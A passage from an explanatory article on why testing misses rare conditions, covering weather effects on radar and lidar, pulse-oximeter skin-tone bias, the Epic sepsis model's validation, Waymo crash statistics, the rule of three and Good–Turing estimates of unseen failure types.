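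Other comparisons may have similar problems. *RADE-Net* (2026) reports that lidar performance drops sharply in fog, rain, sleet and snow, while every radar model does notably better in bad weather than in normal weather. Bad weather is unlikely to improve a radar, so the bad-weather recordings may contain easier scenes. Weather labels are also crude. *RAF* (2026) sorts 58 recordings from the K-Radar dataset by how much of the camera's view is blocked. The view is clear in 21 and partly blocked in 28. In the other nine, no objects are visible, so no improvement in image recognition could help.

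Experiments with artificial weather can still confound the effect of weather with other effects. *Fusion-Based Semantic Segmentation and 3D Reconstruction Using Radar–LiDAR Point Clouds* uses recordings of people at close range in clear air, at medium range in light fog and at long range in dense fog. The researchers did not measure visibility. If a detector does worst in the last group, the results can't show how much of the loss comes from the fog and how much from the distance.

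### Camera noise and driving decisions

The weather studies mostly measure detection, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, studied how degraded images change a driving decision. Both work for Nvidia and tested the company's Alpamayo R1, a model that takes camera images, plans a path and writes a short explanation of its choice. They ran it on 1,996 real driving clips, first unchanged and then with each of eight alterations: four levels of random noise, two levels of artificial fog, one darkening and one brightening.

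The researchers added random changes to the pixels, with a standard deviation (σ) of 10, 30, 50 or 70. Their threshold was the highest σ at which the average error in the planned path stayed within 15% of the error on clean images. The threshold was 50 for all the clips together and 70, the highest level tested, for several manoeuvres.

In 34% of the tests, the altered images changed the model's explanation. The path moved by an average of 21.8 m in those tests, compared with about 4 m in the others. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted these changes into six bands and treated the top two, with average shifts of 76 m and 124 m, as severe. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

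| Manoeuvre | Noise threshold (σ) | Tests with a changed explanation | Severe share of those | Severe share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 50 | 26% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 40% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 70 | 36% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Right turn | 70 | 28% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signal | 70 | 25% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 70 | 36% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The manoeuvres that tolerated the most noise were therefore not the ones with the mildest failures. At a stop signal, the model chooses between stopping and driving on, so a mistake means the car drives on when it should stop. A mistake in lane keeping usually moves the car a little to one side. A safety engineer who looked only at the noise thresholds would misjudge which manoeuvre is more dangerous.

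The difference in severity is more convincing than the difference in thresholds. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their clips, stop signals reached the threshold of 70 in 56% of the samples and intersections in 58%. The 15% rule also allows a larger increase in average error for manoeuvres that had larger errors to begin with, 37 cm at stop signals compared with 20 cm in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that failures at intersections are rare but large, yet the model changed its explanation more often there than in lane keeping.

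The experiment tested one model on one set of clips. Random noise resembles the effect of poor light on a camera more than that of a raindrop on the lens, and artificial fog produced a different ranking of the most affected manoeuvres. The severe cases were large changes in a planned path, not collisions. Still, the experiment shows that using one noise limit for all driving can hide differences that matter for safety.

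### Constructed patients

Some machine-learning models estimate an intensive-care patient's risk of dying. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models respond when a patient's measurements become dangerous. The researchers, led from Virginia Tech, trained several common types of model on hospital records covering 48 hours of each patient's stay.

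The researchers built most of their test cases from the records of five patients who had survived and had healthy readings. They replaced one measurement, such as breathing rate, with values from across the range found in the data, added some natural variation from hour to hour, and kept everything else the same. In other cases they changed two or six measurements together, or lowered the patient's score on a scale of consciousness. They also made 12 cases in which the patient gradually got worse, using the model's own calculations to find the changes most likely to cause errors. They produced 177,507 cases in all.

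The models recognised about 34% of the dangerous conditions. When one measurement was dangerous, three of the main models recognised between 22% and 38% of cases. When several were dangerous, the simplest model recognised 6% and the best 69%. One neural network predicted almost no risk of death for some patients with severely impaired consciousness, but a 58% risk for a patient with a moderate impairment.

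The simplest model, logistic regression, gives each input a fixed weight, so if a higher temperature lowers the predicted risk, it does so at every temperature. But a patient's temperature can be dangerously high or dangerously low. The neural networks could learn a U-shaped curve, with risk rising at both extremes, but mostly did not. One learned it for systolic blood pressure, yet did not predict higher risk for low blood oxygen or very slow breathing. A transformer, a newer type of model, responded better but still missed the danger of very slow breathing and high temperatures. Giving more weight to deaths during training, or adding artificial examples of them, helped little.

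Ordinary accuracy scores hid these weaknesses for two reasons. About 87% of the patients in the main dataset survived, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be about 87% accurate. Scoring deaths separately fixes this problem but not the second. Developers usually test a model on a random share of the same records, here 15%, and extreme readings are as rare in that share as in the rest. In a related experiment on breast cancer survival, a model that identified about 90% of deaths in ordinary tests was right on only 49% of the constructed cases.

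The 34% is not an estimate of how many real patients these models would miss. The researchers labelled a case as a death if its readings stayed in a dangerous range, and doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases. Many real patients survive such readings, partly because staff treat them. Some of the constructed patients are also implausible. Someone who breathes dangerously slowly for two days is unlikely to have normal readings for everything else.

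News coverage omitted this distinction. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* says that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if current models were used. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) describes the result as being about systems that predict hospital deaths, but Pias and colleagues trained their own models and did not test commercial products.

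Some of the findings do not depend on the labels, however. When all six vital signs became dangerously high, the logistic regression model lowered its risk estimate in every case, which is wrong whether or not a particular patient would have died. The measurements were correct, so a better sensor would not have helped.

### Worst cases and conditions nobody varied

The headline percentages from such experiments exaggerate the risk because the settings are extreme. Seidman and Guag accept that a reader is rarely 1 cm from a pump. The percentages also depend on the starting distance and on the choice of readers and devices, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of a hospital's equipment will fail.

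But 1 cm was only the starting distance. Nine of the 11 devices showed some interference, and six still did at more than 30 cm, though the effect on one of these was minor at that distance. One pump failed at over a metre. A hospital can use these distances to decide where to put its readers. To estimate how often pumps will fail, it would also need to know how often readers come that close, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

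Experiments can also be milder than real conditions. The FDA researchers tested only one example of each device and used one reader at a time, while a ward may have several. An experiment can identify the worst case only among the conditions its designers chose to vary. If a laboratory tests pulse oximeters mostly on people with light skin, it may not discover that skin colour affects the readings. Similarly, according to Yang and Bos, snow simulations typically included the flakes in the air but not the snow that settles on cars, and predicted that detection would get steadily worse as snowfall increased.

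## Studies of systems in everyday use

Studies of systems in everyday use can reveal problems that laboratory researchers had no reason to look for, because the systems are used on patients and roads that nobody selected for a test. The pulse oximeter, one of the most common devices in medicine, is a good example.

### Skin colour and the pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red (660 nm) and infrared (940 nm) light through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, and somewhat less infrared.

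Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light reaching the detector flickers. For each colour, the device divides the size of the flicker by the steady level of light. It then compares the two results:

R = (red flicker / red steady level) / (infrared flicker / infrared steady level)

The manufacturer matches values of R to saturations by testing volunteers who breathe low-oxygen air. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.72 gives 92%.

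Skin pigment raises the readings of ordinary oximeters because their light-emitting diodes (LEDs) emit a band of wavelengths. If each LED emitted a single wavelength, melanin, the main pigment, would dim the flicker and the steady light by the same fraction, and the division would cancel it out. But melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the red light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer average wavelength, at which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. This lowers R, which raises the reading. If pigment lowered R by 5%, the oximeter would show about 93% for a patient at 92%, and 81.5% for a patient at 80%.

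*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) also links the bias to these broad-spectrum light sources. A pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, supports this explanation. With LED oximeters, the gap between readings for people with dark and light skin widened as their oxygen levels fell. There was almost no gap with a prototype that used lasers, which emit a much narrower band of wavelengths.

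### Ten volunteers and one error score

Researchers first reported problems with pulse oximeters on dark skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The required tests were poorly suited to finding these problems. The international standard requires readings from only ten people and does not mention skin tone. In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, including at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers may have tested a diverse group without saying so in the summary, but a hospital choosing an oximeter could not tell.

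The standard also judges a device by a single score, which combines its bias (the average error) with its random error:

score = √(bias² + random error²)

Suppose an oximeter has a random error of 2.5 percentage points and no bias in eight volunteers, but reads 1.5 points too high in the two with dark skin. The bias raises its score for the whole group only from 2.50 to 2.59. The standard allows a score of up to 4, so the device passes easily, and the result does not show the bias in the two volunteers.

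In 2020 doctors at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood tests in hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites the same figures. The study revived interest in the problem, but it could not show how the error varied with skin pigment because it compared patients by race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour.

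Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone directly with an instrument that analyses reflected light. They tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's health service had supplied to Covid patients at home. The 903 patients in the study were in intensive care, where staff were already taking arterial blood. At the same true saturation, the average reading was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with dark skin than for one with light skin, depending on the model.

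Such a small bias can have a large effect near a threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, a nurse should act on any reading of 94% or less, and the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. Without bias, 16% of readings are above 94%. With an upward bias of 1.5 points, 40% are. Martin and colleagues found similar differences between skin tones. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the five models showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin.

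False alarms were less common in patients with dark skin. All five oximeter models read too low at high saturations, and the upward bias from skin pigment partly corrected this. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. But the bias is dangerous for patients who are short of oxygen, because it makes their saturation look higher than it is.

These effects may differ in size on hospital monitors. The five models were cheap home devices, and critically ill patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, which makes the bias worse. Martin and colleagues cite a study of a hospital oximeter that also read considerably too high in patients with dark skin, but the study included only 12 people.

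FDA issued a safety warning in 2021 and, according to its *Pulse Oximeters*, draft guidance on testing in January 2025. The draft recommends testing at least 150 participants with a wide range of skin tones. MedTech Dive reports that the draft also asks manufacturers to evaluate oximeters already on the market. But the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 points between people with very light and very dark skin, which is about the largest difference Martin and colleagues found. A device could therefore meet its criteria and still miss low oxygen much more often in patients with dark skin.

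The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among FDA's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### How the error reaches alarms and risk scores

Hospital wards use oximeter readings in other calculations. Britain's National Early Warning Score, a simple points system, gives three points for a saturation of 91% or less and two points for 92% or 93%. Three points for any one vital sign should prompt an urgent review. If an oximeter reads 92% when the patient's true saturation is 91%, the total is only one point too low, but the reading no longer triggers a review by itself.

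Learned models can inherit the same error. A widely used model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model's inputs include vital signs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It is unclear how much oximeter bias changes its scores. Retraining the model on a hospital's own records would not necessarily help, because those records contain the same biased readings and only some patients have an arterial blood test to check the readings against.

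### Sepsis alerts before and during the pandemic

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an external validation, which tested the model on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. The test covered about 38,000 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

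Epic's sepsis model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise. The first model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a high score might give them no new information.

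*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in earlier validations at other hospitals ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (strong). The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

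The Covid pandemic then changed the mix of patients at every hospital. This was a severe distribution shift, which the developers could not have included because the disease did not yet exist. In a study of 24 American hospitals, the daily number of sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Not all the extra alerts were false, because hospitals had postponed routine operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, and Covid itself can cause sepsis. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020.

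### The updated sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 visits, including emergency department visits, at nine hospitals in four American health systems. The second version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

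To compare the four systems, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis patients before onset. The table converts their results into patients per 1,000 visits.

| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis | Flagged | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 164 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 64 | 38 | 26 | 109 | 26% |
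| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 63 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 | 20% |

The last column gives the positive predictive value, the share of flags that were correct, which depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

These counts leave out some of the patients who became ill fastest. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and if they count as missed, the model flagged only about 42% of sepsis patients there in time.

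To catch 60% of patients with sepsis, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 and Emory needed 37, even though both had tuned the model locally. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases started in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict because these patients often have several other problems that affect the same measurements.

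The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so staff see more alerts than the table shows. Between 21 and 35 scores exceeded the threshold for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The model seems to give some useful warning. Among patients it correctly flagged, the typical flag came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered a relevant test or antibiotics, depending on the system. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better as a result.

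They also found no major differences in accuracy by race, sex or age beyond those linked to how common sepsis was. But their definition of sepsis required staff to have taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed counted as not having it. An audit that uses this definition cannot detect cases that both the model and the staff missed.

TechTarget quotes Epic as saying that its current model includes local tuning to address differences between sites. The tuning probably helps, but the differences remain large, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, which lacks it. Performance does not have to vary this much between sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a different model, Sepsis Watch, at four sites in a community health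 system and found an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has too few specialists to examine everyone at risk. Google developed a model that detects the damage in photographs of the eye, and it performed about as well as specialists on stored images. Beede and colleagues then followed its use in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020).

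The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken, and bright light shrinks the pupil, so less of the camera's flash enters the eye. Slow internet connections added to the delays because the clinics had to upload each image. The system worked as intended in detecting poor images and not grading them. But it then referred the patient to a specialist, even when a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. For some patients, the referral meant a long journey and a day without pay.

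*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), a larger study with better results, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists who graded the same photographs. About 32% of patients were still referred, for reasons including disease and unreadable images. The model was accurate in ordinary clinics, but its accuracy does not show how many healthy people had to travel because of a bad photograph. Darkening the rooms where the photographs were taken might have reduced that number for less money than improving the model.

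### Counting recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls give a broader view than evidence about any one device. Three studies counted recalls of products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices and reached quite different totals.

| Study | Data up to | Devices | Devices recalled | Recalls counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | November 2024 | 950 | 60 | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | August 2024 | 903 | 43 | Not used |
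| Chen and colleagues | March 2024 | 878 | Not given | 162 |

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one software flaw affecting five listed devices can count as five recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted each device once, however often its maker recalled it. This explains most of the gap between 182 recalls in the first study and 43 recalled devices in the second, but not why the first found 60 recalled devices. The studies' coverage differed by three months and 47 devices, which could account for some of that difference, and the teams may also have matched recalls to devices differently.

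Lee and colleagues report that 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation, but only about 3.4% of all devices had a recall in their first year. Ren and colleagues found a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall, so more than half of the recalled devices in their study were recalled more than a year after authorisation. Many AI devices are new, and a device authorised in 2023 has had little time for a late recall, so early recalls make up a larger share now than they eventually will.

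The two teams also examined whether devices with less clinical evidence had more recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices with no clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes the possibility of no difference.

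That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. Ren and colleagues still call missing information a significant factor, because they counted any effect that had at least an 80% probability of being real under their model. With more than 30 candidate factors, 43 recalled devices are hardly enough to establish whether missing information affects recalls. Hardware showed a stronger pattern, as products combining it with software had about 4.5 times the recall rate of software alone. This may be because hardware adds ways to fail that are unrelated to AI, such as a faulty battery.

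A recall of an AI medical device need not involve a condition its designers failed to model. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls by official cause. Software design accounted for 42%, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. "Software design" could cover an ordinary programming error or a model that fails on a kind of patient its developers left out. None of the recalls had the code "software in the use environment", but surroundings may still have played a part, because a manufacturer could reasonably have filed such a failure under design.

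Not every unmodelled condition leads to a recall. FDA responded to the oximeter bias with a warning and draft guidance, and the Thai clinics' dark-room problem required no change to the product. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. Recall counts may be useful for comparing types of device, but they are a poor measure of how often devices fail under conditions their designers did not model.

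### Waymo's crash rate

The best figures on everyday use of driverless cars come from Waymo, which reports about 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. It compares its crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the areas where it operates. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a difference of 47, which implies about three crashes for Waymo and about 50 for human drivers. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. EVwire also gives a figure of 82% fewer for crashes with any injury, a difference of 707.

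The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently assessed about 50 million driverless miles. Its data covered several companies, and only 22% of the 736 crashes were ones that people would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where Waymo operates. Figures for a single city can be much weaker evidence. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that in Atlanta, average drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo had none. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none over that distance.

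Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. One concern is whether Waymo's miles and the human benchmark cover similar driving. Waymo (2023) said that a meaningful comparison must account for road types, traffic, weather and hours of operation. Waymo has described its human benchmark as covering surface streets (roads other than freeways). Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so the comparison is fair only if Waymo leaves out its own freeway miles or adds freeway driving to the benchmark.

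Weather is harder to match because Waymo can pause its service in a storm, as it has done in the Bay Area, while many people still have to drive home. The human benchmark then includes dangerous miles that Waymo avoided, but this probably has little effect on the overall result. Suppose that 2% of human driving takes place in severe weather and has three times the usual crash rate. Leaving out those miles would lower the average human crash rate by only about 4%, far too little to explain a gap of 82%.

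More seriously, the average reflects only the conditions Waymo's cars drove in. They drove 60% of their miles in Los Angeles and Phoenix, two of the driest large cities in the United States, and none of the five areas in the total gets regular winter snow.

### A good average and a dangerous condition

A fleet can also have a low average crash rate while handling some situations it encounters very badly. EVwire's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 862 injury crashes over the distance Waymo drove, or 3.9 per million miles. Waymo had about 155, or 0.7 per million miles.

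If one mile in 10,000 involved a difficult condition, such as water across an unlit road, a typical American would drive about one such mile a year, and Waymo's fleet would have driven about 22,000. Over that distance, human drivers would have had 0.09 injury crashes if they crashed at their usual rate. Driverless cars would have had about nine if they were 100 times as dangerous as people in those conditions. Adding nine crashes to Waymo's total would change the reduction from 82% to 81%.

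The same weakness would matter far more in a city where the condition was common. If the condition made up 1% of all miles there, the fleet would have about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles, more than the human rate of 3.9. The software's good record elsewhere would still be accurate.

These numbers are hypothetical, and nothing in Waymo's data suggests a weakness of that size. But ruling one out would require separate counts of miles and crashes for each condition, not just totals by city.

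## What testing can show about rare conditions

A separate count of failures in a rare condition would often be zero, because the fleet has seldom encountered that condition. A count of zero limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but it does not prove that the system is safe in that condition.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so one result does not affect the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p. The chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). Setting this equal to 5% gives the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-20 fluke:

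e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would end without a failure. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what people knew before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

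American roads had an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need about 273 million miles without a death. Waymo's 221 million driverless miles would not be enough even if no one had died. The required distance increases as human drivers get safer. At the department's estimated rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, it would be 303 million miles.

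*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough.

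These are minimum distances, because they assume no failures. If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the requirement at the 2025 rate rises to about 431 million miles. The company also has to choose its test before it starts because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, extending a test after a failure makes it too easy to pass. If a company planned the shorter test but extended it to 431 million miles after one death, a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

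Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers.

Hospital trials are much smaller. In an invented but realistic example, 1,200 patients wear a monitor during a six-month trial and it harms none of them. The upper bound on the rate of harm is 1 in 400, so a hospital that treats 20,000 such patients a year could still see 50 harmed. The bound on missed emergencies is weaker, because only patients who deteriorate test the alarm. If 60 patients deteriorated and the monitor caught every case, it might still miss about 5% of emergencies in the long run.

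The trial may also include no patients with a given rare condition. If one patient in 2,000 takes a drug that disturbs the sensor, there is a 55% chance that none of the 1,200 patients in the trial takes it. Results from patients on the same ward are also not fully independent, since one wireless fault can affect all of them.

### Many rare conditions

Finding and fixing failures works well when a few conditions cause most of them, but badly when the same number of failures is spread across many rare conditions.

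Suppose 1,000 conditions each occur once in 10 million miles, and the car fails whenever it meets one. Together they cause one failure every 10,000 miles. In a million test miles, the chance of meeting any particular condition is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, so the test reveals about 95 of the 1,000. If engineers fix all 95 perfectly, the failure rate falls by only 9.5%. The table compares this with a single condition that causes the same number of failures.

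| | One common condition | 1,000 rare conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before testing | One per 10,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| Failures in a million test miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Different conditions found | 1 | About 95 |
| Failures after fixing them | None | One per 11,050 miles |

More test driving lowers the failure rate only slowly. In the second case, halving the rate would take about 7 million test miles, and cutting it by 90% would take 23 million.

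Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made this heavy-tail argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same test reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. In his summary of a related paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a vehicle acceptably safe.

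The argument depends on how heavy the tail is, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one slide. It also assumes that each fix works for only one condition. If the 1,000 conditions came in groups of three, and fixing one also fixed the other two, a million test miles would cut the failure rate by 26% instead of 9.5%. Learned models may generalise this way. But Koopman notes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that retraining sometimes fails to correct even the problem it was meant to fix. If half the fixes failed, the cut in the original example would be less than 5%.

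### Estimating what has not appeared yet

A company can check its own records for signs of a heavy tail. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of types seen exactly once:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all events

To see why, we can shuffle all the recorded events and look at the last one. Its type is absent from the other events only if that type occurs exactly once in the record. The chance of this is the number of types seen once divided by the total number of events. The chance that the next real event is of a new type should be about the same.

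Suppose a fleet records 200 failures in a million miles. Twenty types account for 164 of them, each appearing at least twice, and the other 36 are each the only one of their type. The estimated share of failures that belong to unseen types is 36/200, or 18%. If engineers fixed every type in the record, about 36 failures per million miles would remain, all of types they had never seen.

The estimate also distinguishes the two cases in the table, which the total number of failures cannot do. With 1,000 rare conditions, about 90 of the 100 failures would be the only ones of their type, so the estimate is about 90%, which is correct. With one common condition, the estimate is zero.

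The result depends heavily on how people sort events into types. If the company merged its 36 single failures into broad groups such as "animal" and "unusual vehicle", the estimate could fall almost to zero without any change on the road. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the opposite effect with data from motion sensors worn during 14 activities. When the researchers also divided the data by sensor tilt and movement intensity, the 14 categories became 78, and a larger share of the data fell into categories with few examples.

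The hospital analysis sorts 275 admissions by main diagnosis and reports that about 95% of the probability lay in "under-supported" states, meaning that about 261 of the admissions had a main diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times in the sample. It does not mean that 95% of future patients would have a new diagnosis. Such a high figure is unsurprising with only 275 admissions and a detailed list of diagnoses. A model may also still work for a patient with a rare diagnosis if the patient's measurements resemble those in its training data.

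The Good–Turing estimate can mislead in other ways. It counts only failures that somebody noticed, and it gives a scratched bumper the same weight as a death. If 20 taxis fail in the same flood on one afternoon, it treats them as independent failures, which makes the flood look like a common condition. If a record contains ten failures, all of one type, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is zero, but ten failures are far too few to rule out other types.

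### When future conditions differ from the test

All these calculations suppose that future conditions are drawn in the same way as the tested ones. The overall failure rate is an average over conditions:

failure rate = sum of (share of each condition × failure rate in that condition)

A test cannot show how often a system fails in a condition the test did not include. For example, trials with moose in Sweden, however many engineers run, cannot set an upper limit on how often a car will misjudge a hopping kangaroo in Australia.

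The same is true of hospitals. Suppose the monitor in the 1,200-patient trial moves to another hospital, where 2% of patients belong to a group that the trial left out. Without other evidence, the monitor could fail for all of them, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.25% to about 2.2%. The untested group accounts for 2 percentage points of that.

Miles driven before a software update are also weaker evidence about the updated software. Waymo's record before August 2025 could not have revealed the school-bus error that a new release introduced that month. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need more than a year on a single version to collect 273 million miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) lists updates and changing surroundings among the main weaknesses of RAND's calculation.

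Strigini (2025), replying in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is usually wrong but defends the calculation because it shows what a test could prove in the best case. If a company's claim fails even then, it will also fail in a changing world. Strigini and Bev Littlewood made a similar argument in 1993 about commercial aircraft, for which the target was one accident in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion accident-free hours, so the limited flying before certification could add almost nothing to confidence that an aircraft met the target.

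Engineers have proposed many ways to reduce road testing. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road tests. The assessments are their own judgement, and a subsidiary of the car-parts maker Continental funded the work.

### Using evidence from before the test

RAND's calculation uses only the miles driven, but companies also check their cars in other ways before putting them on the road. A Bayesian analysis can include this earlier evidence in an initial estimate of the failure rate, then update the estimate as test results arrive.

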